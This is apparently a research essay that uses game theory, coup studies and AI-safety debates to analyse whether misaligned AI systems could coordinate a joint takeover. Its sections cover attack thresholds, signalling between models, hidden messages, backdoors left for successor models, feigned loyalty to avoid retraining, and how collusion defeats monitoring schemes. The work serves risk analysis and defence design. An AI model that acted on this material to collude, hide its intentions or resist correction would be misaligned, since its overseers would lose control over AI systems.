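No attack can succeed without both systems, so the bystander's payoff never arises. If *p* is the probability that the other system joins, joining is worth 2,500 × *p* and abstaining is worth 1,500. A system therefore joins only if *p* is above 0.6. Attacking is no longer a dominant strategy, and the game is now a coordination game with two stable outcomes, joint attack and peace. Both systems would do better from a joint attack, but neither will attack if it thinks the other has only a 50% chance of joining.

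An uneven division of the gains makes agreement harder. If victory would bring one system 3,000 and the other 2,000, the first needs to be only 50% confident that its partner will join the strike, while the second needs to be 75% confident. It is a separate question whether AI systems with different goals could agree on shares, as *Scheming AIs* imagines, and then trust each other to honour them.

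Now suppose both systems expect people to attack every AI system, whatever it does. In the original matrix, an AI side that holds back while people attack gets 0, and mutual attack is worth 1,000. Each system therefore gets 0 by abstaining and 500 from a joint attack. A lone attacker still gets 0, so attacking is the better choice if there is any chance that the other system will join. The restraint disappears even though a joint attack is now worth only a fifth of what it was.

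If both systems think there is a 50% chance that people will attack them all, abstaining is worth 750 and a joint attack is worth 1,500, so each needs to be only 50% confident that the other will join the attack, instead of 60%. If they think the chance is 80%, each needs to be only 33% confident.

Division among AI systems may not keep the peace, because attacking is also the dominant strategy for people in Salib and Goldstein's matrix. AI systems that accepted that matrix would expect people to attack and would have no reason to hold back. Needing a partner restrains a system only if it believes that people will leave it alone as long as it leaves them alone. People would have to be able to tell attackers from bystanders and be willing to spare the bystanders.

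### Larger groups and the fate of bystanders

If ten systems must all act, with the same payoffs for each, a system needs to be 60% confident that all nine others will join. If the others decide independently, each of them has to be about 94.5% likely to join. If any six of the ten are enough, and systems that stay out keep what they had, each of the others has to be only about 54% likely to join.

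These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the systems decide independently. If the ten systems are copies that always decide alike, the chance that all nine others join equals the chance that any given one does, and 60% is enough however many there are. The number of AI systems is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack would be to assemble, unless one also knows how closely their decisions are linked.

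Adding players may also make conflict more likely if they can threaten one another. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), adding a third language-model agent to a game of mutual threat raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

Once an attack can succeed without everybody, the fate of bystanders starts to matter. Suppose there are three systems with the payoffs used above, that any two can win, and that each of the others joins independently with probability *p*:

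| What the winners do to a bystander | Bystander's payoff | A system joins if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | 0 | above 0.32 |
| Leave it as it was | 1,500 | above 0.37 |
| Make it better off than the attackers | 3,000 | between 0.50 and 0.75 |

In the bottom row, a system that is nearly sure the other two will attack prefers to leave the attack to them. This is the free-rider problem, and it could stall an attack by systems that like one another's goals but also care about surviving. It matters less for systems that care only about the result, such as the copies that would each volunteer for deletion so that somebody could prove a conjecture.

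The threat of being destroyed by the winners makes surprisingly little difference to whether an attack starts. It lowers the required probability *p* that each other system joins only from 0.37 to 0.32, because at that level the other two would both join only about one time in ten. The threat grows as the attack becomes more likely. At *p* = 0.8, a system that the winners would destroy can expect 540 from abstaining and 2,400 from joining.

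*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) treats this kind of fear as central to military coups. The winners purge the losers, so officers who have not taken sides rush to join instead of waiting to benefit from risks that others take. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a coup, but too much of it deters officers from joining. Purges also hurt those who carry them out, and if officers expect enough terror, they no longer think the state is worth seizing or the junta worth joining. AI systems might likewise see little point in attacking if eliminating the bystanders afterwards would use up most of the gains.

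### Two equilibria

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a workshop talk to researchers, Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and would fight any war. People rely mainly on AI systems to detect bad behaviour by other AI systems. A single misbehaving system poses little danger because the others will oppose or report it. But Christiano thinks that if all of them wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expects AI systems to be able to take over even in futures that go well, where they do not want to.

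Christiano compares misaligned AI systems that cannot succeed alone to people contemplating a revolt or a coup. The same systems with the same goals could be in either of two equilibria. In one, each system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it defects. In the other, each system defects because it expects the others to defect too, so none is deterred.

As long as no attack can win, a system that would join a winning attack behaves the same as one that never would. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an attack could win. Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and says he has in mind probabilities in the tens of percent.

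His account does not require the systems to share a goal. He considers the possibility that training rewards systems for good measured results, and that each comes to want control over its own measurements. Their goals would differ in whose measurements each wants to control, but they would have little to fight over after a victory, since each could take control of its own reward signal without interfering with the others'.

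He adds that AI systems' obedience becomes less stable as takeover becomes easier. A few defections would change nothing if overpowering people were very difficult, but if it were easy, a small number of defectors might show all the others that it was time to defect too.

### Which equilibrium would prevail?

The economic theory of global games, which are coordination games whose players each have slightly different information, partly answers this question. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin explain it in *Global Games* (2000) with an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which two players decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets *θ* if the other also invests and *θ* − 1 otherwise. A player who stays out gets 0. If *θ* is between 0 and 1 and both players know its value, there are two stable outcomes, as in the two-system example.

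Now suppose that each player has only a private estimate of *θ*, with a small error. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A player whose estimate is slightly above 0 knows that the other's may be below 0, so it stays out too. A player with a slightly higher estimate then has a reason to stay out, and so on upwards. The same argument runs downwards from 1, where investing is better whatever the other does. The two arguments meet at 0.5, so each player invests if its estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below. This holds however small the errors are.

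A player whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not. Morris and Shin show that a similar rule works for large groups, where each player should act as if every level of participation by the others were equally likely.

The rule favours peace in the two-system example, because each system needs 60% confidence in the other and the rule gives it only 50%. It favours attack once the systems put the chance of a general human attack above 50%. With ten systems and bystanders who keep what they had, the rule leads to an attack if four or fewer systems are enough to win, to peace if six or more are needed, and to a tie at five. If the winners would destroy bystanders, the systems attack whenever six or fewer are enough. These results support Christiano's claim that easier takeover means less stability, and put rough numbers on it.

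*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies the same theory to coups. In the simplest version of its model, a regime falls if the share of potential participants needed to overthrow it is below a critical level. That level is a participant's gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the participant's loss from failure. With the payoffs used here, a system gains 1,000 from joining a successful attack and loses 1,500 from joining a failed one, so the critical share is 1,000 / 2,500, or 40%.

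The reasoning that leads to 0.5 starts from players who would invest or stay out whatever the other player did. Such players may be very unlikely, but the possibility that they exist affects every player's choice. Morris and Shin note that van Damme connected this with Schelling's work on surprise attack. In Schelling's basic model, the layers of suspicion did not add to the original danger because both players knew the odds. Here, each player has private information, and a small doubt can spread until it determines the outcome.

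The theory assumes that joining becomes more attractive as more systems join, which is not true when systems want to free-ride. Baker and colleagues report that laboratory experiments have given the theory only limited support, and that models of players who reason just a few steps ahead often fit the results better. Nobody knows how many steps ahead advanced AI systems would reason about one another.

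### What could set off an attack

Christiano suggests three ways in which AI systems might move from general obedience to general defection. One is an outside shock, such as a war between states, which would make it harder for people to notice problems and respond to them. In the joining condition, a war might lower *k*, the number of systems needed to win. It could also lower *c* if frightened governments began shutting down AI systems indiscriminately.

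Another possibility is a cascading loss of control. A few systems decide that a takeover would probably succeed and start to misbehave. The world becomes stranger, more systems conclude that people are losing control, and those systems join in.

Granovetter (1978) provides the standard model of such cascades. A person's threshold for joining a riot is the proportion of the group he would have to see join first. Instigators have a threshold of 0% and will riot alone, while people who would never join have a threshold of 100%. Suppose a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The instigator starts, the person with a threshold of 1% follows, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person with the 1% threshold had a threshold of 2% instead, nobody would follow the instigator. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, so an observer who measured only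 the average could not predict which one would riot.

Unlike the members of Granovetter's crowd, all instances of one AI model may have much the same threshold. Suppose three models each account for a third of the AI systems in use, with thresholds of 0%, 30% and 60%. When the first model attacks, a third of all systems are attacking, so the second model joins. That raises the share to two thirds, so the third model joins too. If the second model had a threshold of 40%, the attack would stop at one third. A few developers' decisions could therefore determine whether an attack spreads to every model. A mistake with one model could also add a third of all systems to an attack at once, leaving little time to react.

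Signals between models are the remaining trigger. Christiano expects that systems that thought it was time to strike would want to tell the others. They would face some obstacles. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from four families played a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by hunting the stag together and badly by hunting it alone. The models never coordinated without communication, and did so only about half the time when they could exchange one-word messages.

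A public signal may coordinate action better than private messages. Morris and Shin explain that markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious because each trader learns what the others have just heard, even if the announcement contains nothing new about the economy. In the model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, members of the elite likewise overreact to protests, a public sign of discontent, because they know their peers have seen them too. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita in which a revolutionary vanguard uses small acts of violence to show that the regime is vulnerable, hoping to set off a wider revolt. Similarly, a minor attack by one AI system might matter mainly because it publicly showed every other system how weakly people responded.

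Minor attacks would also warn people. Christiano said that whether AI systems might take over one country before the rest of the world depends on what they want. Systems that would settle for 30 seconds of control over a computer would cause small, strange failures that could serve as evidence of the problem. He worries that developers would respond simply by training systems not to do such things, and that the systems would learn to avoid half-measures and wait for a larger opportunity. In Granovetter's model, removing the instigators prevents the riot, but this kind of training might do that while leaving the other systems as ready to join as before.

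### What coups show about joining the winning side

The best evidence that armed people reason in this way comes from coups. For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups there or resisted them. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes his argument that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer tries to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the side they expected to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers.

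This is why plotters try to seize the radio station, and why Singh thinks they should use it to announce that they have already won. A stronger side can lose for the same reason. On Singh's account, the Soviet officials who tried to seize power in 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters became so unsure of their own soldiers that they called off the attack on the parliament.

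Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, adds that surviving a coup attempt can protect a regime, because officers learn that it is fairly strong. They may then not rebel however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to. If people visibly defeated an AI uprising, that might deter other AI systems in the same way.

Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. That claim stopped being credible when people learned that Hitler had survived the officers' bomb, because both sides believed soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Because the emperor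 was considered divine, nobody who mattered could go on supporting the rebels.

Shared beliefs shaped what officers expected of one another in both cases. If developers could reliably train many AI systems to refuse to take part in an attack, fewer systems would be available to join. The remaining systems would also be less willing to attack if they knew that many others would refuse.

A few loyal participants can decide the outcome if they are in the right place. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, which Singh uses to illustrate the power of messaging, collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Capozza's model gives no weight to numbers, only to weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power. The same may be true of AI systems. One system that controls security in a large data centre could matter more than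 a million customer-service chatbots, in which case *k* is a poor measure of what an attack needs.

### Where the comparison with coups breaks down

Officers in the same army know one another, so they can sound out a colleague in private and judge whether he is lying. AI systems may have no private channel, and any message they receive could come from people testing them. A developer can show a model the same false opportunity thousands of times and record what it does, which no government can do with a colonel. A system that understood this would need stronger evidence than an officer would before it believed that an uprising had begun.

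Misaligned systems also have to hide from one another. The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised both their leaders and the people who took part, because those who disliked their governments had hidden it from everyone. An AI system that pretends to be loyal to avoid retraining may also convince other AI systems, each of which then thinks it would be acting alone. This makes the obedient equilibrium harder to leave. But a single public event could reveal much hidden disloyalty at once, and neither people nor AI systems would see the change coming.

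Both sides in a coup usually want to rule the same country and don't want to ruin it. Orbach reports Singh's view that this makes them reluctant to use great force, and that the losers tend to surrender or flee once the other side gains the advantage. AI systems with conflicting goals may not share such an interest, and a system that expects to be deleted has no reason to surrender.

Most of these models also treat the regime as passive. Its strength is fixed, and the outcome depends on whether enough people challenge it. But humanity can change the game while the AI systems are still deciding. It can make an attack harder to win, but it can also make waiting look unsafe to all of them by visibly preparing for a general shutdown. Capozza finds something similar in coups, where selective terror protects regimes but indiscriminate terror topples them.

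## Could AI systems with different goals agree on a joint strike and keep to it?

Two AI systems that want different things might both gain from overpowering people, much as two rival states might both gain from carving up a third. They would first have to agree on who gets what. Each would then have to trust the other to keep its word, with no court to enforce the agreement and with people watching for signs of a plot. This commitment problem, which can also push states into war with each other, could prevent a joint strike.

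Writers on AI risk have proposed several ways AI systems with different goals could agree on a joint strike and keep to it. The systems might treat their choices as linked, read one another's code, build a joint successor, or bargain with one another better than they can with people.

### Similar reasoners

In the 1960s Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later version by Howard, who compared the players to two good students who do the same sum and so get the same answer. The two copies planning an escape could stay silent for the same reason. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Philosophers connect it with evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act it would be most glad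 to learn it had chosen, whether or not the act causes the good result.

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents may often meet others built on the same model. They would then have more chances to reason this way than people do.

Two AI systems could keep to a deal without being perfect copies of each other, if each thinks the other is likely enough to make the same choice. Suppose two systems have defeated humanity and agreed to share the proceeds, with the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's matrix. Each gets 3,000 if both honour the deal and 1,000 if both betray it. If only one betrays it, that system gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If a system thinks the other will match its choice with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3,000*q* from honouring the deal and 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*) from betraying it. Honouring the deal is better if *q* is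 above about 71%. But a system that considers only what its own choice causes will betray its partner whatever *q* is.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that superintelligent systems that started out with different designs and goals might unite because their choices are linked. They all reason about the same reality, so their methods should converge as they get better at reasoning. Each could then predict the others by consulting its own reasoning, and they could settle on a conspiracy without exchanging a message. Ruthenis compares humans to one of three suspects whom the police question separately. The other two know each other well enough to invent the same alibi. The third can't guess it, so his story stands out as a lie, even though the others bear him no ill will.

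However, good reasoners with different goals should often make different choices. By Ruthenis's own argument, the best action depends on a system's goals as well as its situation, so one superintelligence might predict another perfectly and find that it intends to cheat. Ruthenis replies that any system tempted to cheat would realise that the others had reached the same conclusion, that nobody could then cooperate, and that all of them would lose. This reply works if the systems are in similar positions, but it is much less convincing if one of them is so strong that its partner's betrayal would hardly matter.

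Carlsmith discusses a harder case, in which the parties never meet. As in his earlier example, he imagines GPT-6 planting a backdoor that will let GPT-8 escape, but now the two have quite different goals and GPT-6 expects a share of power in return. By the time GPT-8 could share power, it would already have what it wanted. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. He does best if he is the kind of person who pays, even though he gains nothing by paying once he has arrived.

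Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-wrote the paper with Barasz, expects advanced AI systems to keep such bargains. But GPT-6 would have to predict a system that did not exist yet, whereas the driver can look at the hitchhiker's face. Carlsmith thinks the possibility of such bargains deserves serious attention, but he also thinks Yudkowsky too quickly assumes they are feasible for systems only somewhat more capable than people, in a world that people still run.

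### Reading one another's code

A system that could read its partner's code might not have to guess whether the partner would keep to the agreement. Theorists study this with games in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

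A program called CliqueBot can cooperate without any risk of exploitation, because it cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. But this makes it very fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one copy has an added comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, the original will defect against it. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but if both try this, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever finishes.

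Barasz and colleagues analyse a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program's move depends on what it can prove about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X.

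Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of X, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and X would be true. The formal system in which the programs search for proofs can therefore prove, from their code, that X is true if X is provable. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove X. Given enough computing time, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

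FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which wastes a chance to exploit it. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a further proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The programs compare as follows:

| | Exact copy | Same program, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
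| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. Each checks only what the other program will do, not what its designer wants. If AI systems could read one another in this way, they could commit to a joint strike and a division of the spoils without sharing any goal.

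Today's AI systems are not programs of this kind, and nobody knows how to prove from a model's weights what it will do. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) prove their results for institutions that can see each other's true operating procedures in full. Even then, some designs that one might expect to defect against each other cooperate, and vice versa. Critch and his colleagues conclude that outcomes in these games are still counterintuitive and poorly understood.

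Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read strategic code. They showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that involved chance. In another experiment, instances of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them and could read their opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Instances told to use deception put feints into their code but did not score much better than their opponents.

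These models could read short programs fairly well, but they misjudged one in eight, so their readings fall far short of proof. A plotter that misjudged its partner might not get another chance. An AI system could write a short program to control its part of an attack and show the program to the others. It would then have to convince them that the program was in control and that the system could not override it.

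Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that secretly wants to make staples and hides in its own code a promise to share power, which an AI that wants to make paperclips finds while checking that code. Carlsmith notes that with neural networks, the first AI would have to be able to rewrite its own weights to include such a promise, the second would have to be able to understand those weights, and both would probably have to keep the method secret from people. He considers the first two strong assumptions for systems that are only somewhat superhuman. Secrecy is a further obstacle, because a developer has much better access to its own model than a rival company's AI does, and could look for such promises too if anyone learned to read them in a network's weights.

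### A jointly built successor

AI systems might avoid having to trust one another for long by replacing themselves with a single new system. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble making managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

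In the usual version of this idea, the successor pursues a weighted sum of its makers' goals. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how good an outcome is for systems A and B, the successor maximises *w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>, where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. This works best if A and B want different resources, because the successor can then give each most of what it wants.

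If the systems want the same resources, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their satisfaction may give everything to one of them. Suppose there are 100 data centres, and each system's satisfaction is proportional to the number that serve its goals. With *w* at 0.51, the successor would give all 100 to A's goals, because each data centre adds 0.51 to the total if it serves A and 0.49 if it serves B. It would split them only if each extra data centre mattered less to a system the more it already had. If satisfaction rose with the square root of the number, equal weights would give each side 50, while a *w* of 0.6 would give A about 69 and B about 31. The systems would therefore have to bargain over *w*, or over explicit shares, much as they would have bargained over the data centres.

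Ruthenis thinks people would not be part of such a merger. If developers had worked out how to specify human values, they would have built an aligned AI and would not need to play misaligned ones off against each other. If they had not, they could not check whether a proposed successor shared their values. An AI that had worked it out could help them, but it would have little reason to add another party to the deal.

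Dai drew two further conclusions in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai replied that systems that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it could not easily merge with one that does not. Dai saw this as a competitive disadvantage for the safer system, but it could also keep that system out of a plot, because the plotters would not want to build a successor that people could still shut down.

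Systems that plan to merge into a single successor must still trust one another while building it, because each has a reason to tamper with it. They could build it somewhere that all of them can monitor and hand over their resources gradually, so that none loses much if another cheats. But they could hardly do this unnoticed while people were still in charge. Ruthenis expects them to wait until after the victory, so each would have to join the strike before it could see the successor that was supposed to protect it. Ruthenis acknowledges that creating this central authority may not be trivial. Humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as treaties, and Ruthenis is confident that superintelligences would too.

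The plan also assumes that AI systems can write down their own goals and build something that reliably pursues them. An AI that could not would have the same difficulty with its successor that its developers had with it.

### Bargaining without people

Ruthenis regards these technical routes as plausible but unnecessary. Powerful groups that hate one another, such as rival oligarchs, often cooperate to exploit weaker ones. Ruthenis thinks they can do this because they communicate more fully with one another than with their victims. They meet more often and understand more of what each other says. At each meeting they can protect their own interests, and whoever is absent tends to lose a little.

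Ruthenis illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. The tribe member offers to show one nation where the resources are, and to help it trap the other, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But before its representatives meet him again, they meet their rivals several times and hint at the offer to win a minor argument. This makes the rivals suspicious and a trap less likely to work. Eventually both nations know about the scheme, and the rivals make a counter-offer that the tribe cannot match. The two nations then cheat the tribe together, although neither planned to at the start.

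In the comments below the essay, a critic said that colonisation had not worked like this. Colonial powers mostly raced and fought one another and rarely cooperated, and local peoples took sides. The critic thought the choice of ally helped explain why the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off for playing both sides. The critic had not claimed that they usually did, only that results varied a great deal. This history gives little support to the idea that AI systems would form a united front. It should not reassure people much either, since the colonial powers took most of a continent without agreeing on how to share it.

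The same critic accused Ruthenis of attacking a weak version of the opposing view. The critic argued that if developers partially align some systems, those systems could form a coalition around their shared concern for people, while systems with no such concern would share only a need for allies. The critic compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and thought that Germany and Japan would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis conceded that the essay had not answered the strongest argument on the other side.

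This reply gives people a reason to value partial success in alignment. Systems with different flaws might also correct one another. If two systems both wanted to keep people alive, but one wanted to abolish human pleasure and the other wanted to maximize it, they might compromise by leaving people as they are. The wartime comparison is less persuasive, because the Soviet Union fought alongside the Allies without sharing their democratic values. A partly aligned coalition might also protect people without leaving them in charge.

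Faster talks do not remove the incentive to bluff. For example, systems A and B might gain 100 between them from a joint strike. Without a deal, A can expect 30, and B can expect either 20 or 50, with equal probability. Only B knows which. If A offers 50, B will accept and A will keep 50. If A offers 20, it has an even chance of keeping 80 or falling back on 30, which averages 55. A therefore does better to offer 20, but half the time B will refuse, even though both would have gained from an offer of 60. Longer talks may not help, because B has an incentive to claim it needs 50 even when it would accept 20.

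*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that failures like this come from the parties' incentives, not a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not prevent them. The survey also describes work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which agents can reveal private information under conditions that keep the disclosure from hurting them, which makes new efficient deals possible. They suggest that AI systems might find this easier than people do, partly because others could read their code. To use that advantage, the plotters would again face the problem of reading a neural network.

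### Would the coalition last?

Even an agreement that all the systems like beforehand may not last after a victory, when they no longer have a common enemy. Two of them could end up like Fearon's gunslingers, especially if whichever moved first could delete the other before it could respond.

A joint strike is less attractive if the systems expect to fight each other afterwards. In the earlier example with two equal systems, a joint attack was worth 2,500 to each and peace was worth 1,500, so each had to be 60% confident that the other would join. Suppose they expect to fight over the combined winnings of 5,000, with even odds, and that the fight will destroy a fifth of the total. A joint attack is then worth 2,000 to each, and each has to be 75% confident. If the fight will destroy two fifths, a joint attack is worth 1,500 to each, no more than peace, so they have no reason to attack.

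A joint strike is even harder to agree on when the systems are unequal. If one system has a 70% chance of winning the later fight and the fight destroys a fifth of the gains, the weaker system can expect 1,200. It has 1,500 under human control, so it will not join even if it is certain that its partner will. The stronger system would promise it half the gains, but cannot make the promise binding. The weaker system would join if it expected people to destroy all AI systems anyway. Mutual attack was worth 1,000 to the AI side in Salib and Goldstein's matrix, so the weaker system's expected share would fall to 240, but it would get nothing by staying out.

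An AI system that expected its partners to betray it would also try to save its best resources for later and let the others take the losses against humanity. This free-riding could cause the strike to fail.

AI systems can cooperate without liking one another. Unless their goals are exact opposites, two rivals may prefer an even chance of ruling the world to the certainty that people will switch them both off. But each could also side with people against the other. An alliance between AI systems is more natural than one with people only if the systems find it easier to reach agreements with one another. The four routes are supposed to explain why they would.

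Recruiting partners is dangerous too, because a system cannot be sure what the others want. Suppose a plotter knows that two of the 20 other systems are secretly loyal to people and would report the plot, but doesn't know which two. If it approaches five of the 20 at random, it has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the loyal ones. Disloyal systems might also inform if they believed that people would treat an informer better than a conspirator.

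An AI system that honestly intended to keep the agreement might be unable to reassure the others, since a trained network cannot yet prove what it values. It may not be certain of its own values either. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems, like many ambitious people, might seek power without a clear idea of what they want it for. Such a system could sincerely promise to share power and then change its mind once it no longer had to share.

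### Drexler and Yudkowsky

Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), argues that people can make collusion fail by design. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, adapts the argument from a report he published in 2019. He sets out the conditions that favour collusion beside those that disrupt it:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
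| **Number of systems** | There are few | There are many |
| **Defectors** | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it |
| **Similarity** | Systems share histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| **Communication** | Any pair can talk freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| **Decisions** | They are repeated and visible | They are one-off and hard to observe |
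| **Knowledge** | All the systems know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of them |

Drexler says that good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. He proposes that some AI models compete to draft plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people then choose a plan. Specialised systems would carry it out in small steps while others monitored them. Using several different models to draft plans improves the result, and independent critics catch more errors. Developers can also use fixed models that treat each problem separately, so the models have no past dealings on which to build trust.

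The diversity of the critics matters more than their number. If a deceptive plan has to get past 20 independent critics, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the 20 critics are copies that always respond alike, the chance is only 5%.

Drexler's argument is strongest for its intended purpose, getting trustworthy answers from untrusted systems. One honest critic can expose a false answer, so a conspiracy to deceive has to include every critic. But a strike may need only some of the systems, as the joining condition showed, so it could succeed even if several refuse. Drexler also claims only that people can build arrangements that resist collusion, not that every collection of AI systems will. Agents that work for different owners, talk over the internet and remember their past dealings meet several of the conditions in the left-hand column.

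*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains that collusion between AI systems matters beyond Drexler's own proposal because many promising safety methods depend on those systems not cooperating. In adversarial training, for example, one system may look for inputs that make another misbehave, and in some oversight schemes one model checks or argues against another's work. These methods might no longer be enough if the models learned to collude without people noticing. If all the models were misaligned in a compatible way, they could collude without having to overcome conflicting interests. Limiting their communication would help only up to a point, because models can hide messages in ordinary text.

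Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect people to keep much smarter systems from cooperating. In an online exchange with Drexler, he imagined 20 such systems that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. Even if their goals differed, each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, based on the range of minds they might have, and cooperate if that likelihood was high enough. People could not join, because they could not model the systems well enough to know which promises to believe. Yudkowsky added that if people understood the systems that well, they could negotiate with a single AI and would not need the other 19.

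Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach to safety would require something closer to a theorem than general claims about clever entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible sets of superintelligences would betray one another, and that people might well keep relatively weak systems from cooperating.

Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how capable the systems are and in what way. Yudkowsky has in mind agents that pursue long-term goals and understand one another far better than people understand them. Drexler rejects the assumption that highly capable systems must be such agents. He thinks systems can perform particular tasks at a superhuman level with limited information and no lasting aims, and that people can combine them without creating anything able to conspire.

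Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagree about what people could achieve with systems too weak to collude. Yudkowsky asked how such systems would stop somebody from building a stronger and more dangerous one six months later. Drexler would use them to design and test defences, which people could put in place with enormous resources before any hostile system was ready. Yudkowsky also objected to having AI systems search for deception in one another, because that would teach the systems to think about minds and how to deceive them. He would prefer one system that worked on a single engineering problem and never thought about minds.

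## Would AI systems hold one another in check, and would that protect people?

Even if AI systems cannot agree on a joint strike, one of them might try to overpower everybody else alone. Its rivals would then have a reason to stop it, and people might hope to live safely among them, as some small countries have lived among large ones. For this to work, AI systems would have to keep any one of them from dominating the rest, and people would have to be better off as a result. The first could happen without the second, since rivals can check each other through a war that ruins everybody nearby.

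### How states check a rising power

The best-known theory of how rivals check one another is balance-of-power theory, whose most influential version is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them, so each has to look after its own survival. When one becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, the others balance against it by forming alliances, building up their own forces and copying whatever made the leader strong. Waltz concluded that domination by one state does not last.

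Balance-of-power theory does not imply that a balance will be peaceful. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) treats the link between balance and peace as a separate question with its own literature. Europe's states stopped Napoleon and Hitler, but only through wars that killed millions of people.

Balancing can also fail because states free-ride, each leaving others to stop a rising power. Political scientists call this buck-passing, and having more potential defenders can make it worse. Suppose one defender is enough to stop the rising power, each state that defends loses 20, and every state gains 100 if the power is stopped. If there are two states and they cannot coordinate, then in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each defends with a probability of 80%, and nobody defends 4% of the time. With ten states, each defends with a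 probability of only 16%, and nobody defends 17% of the time.

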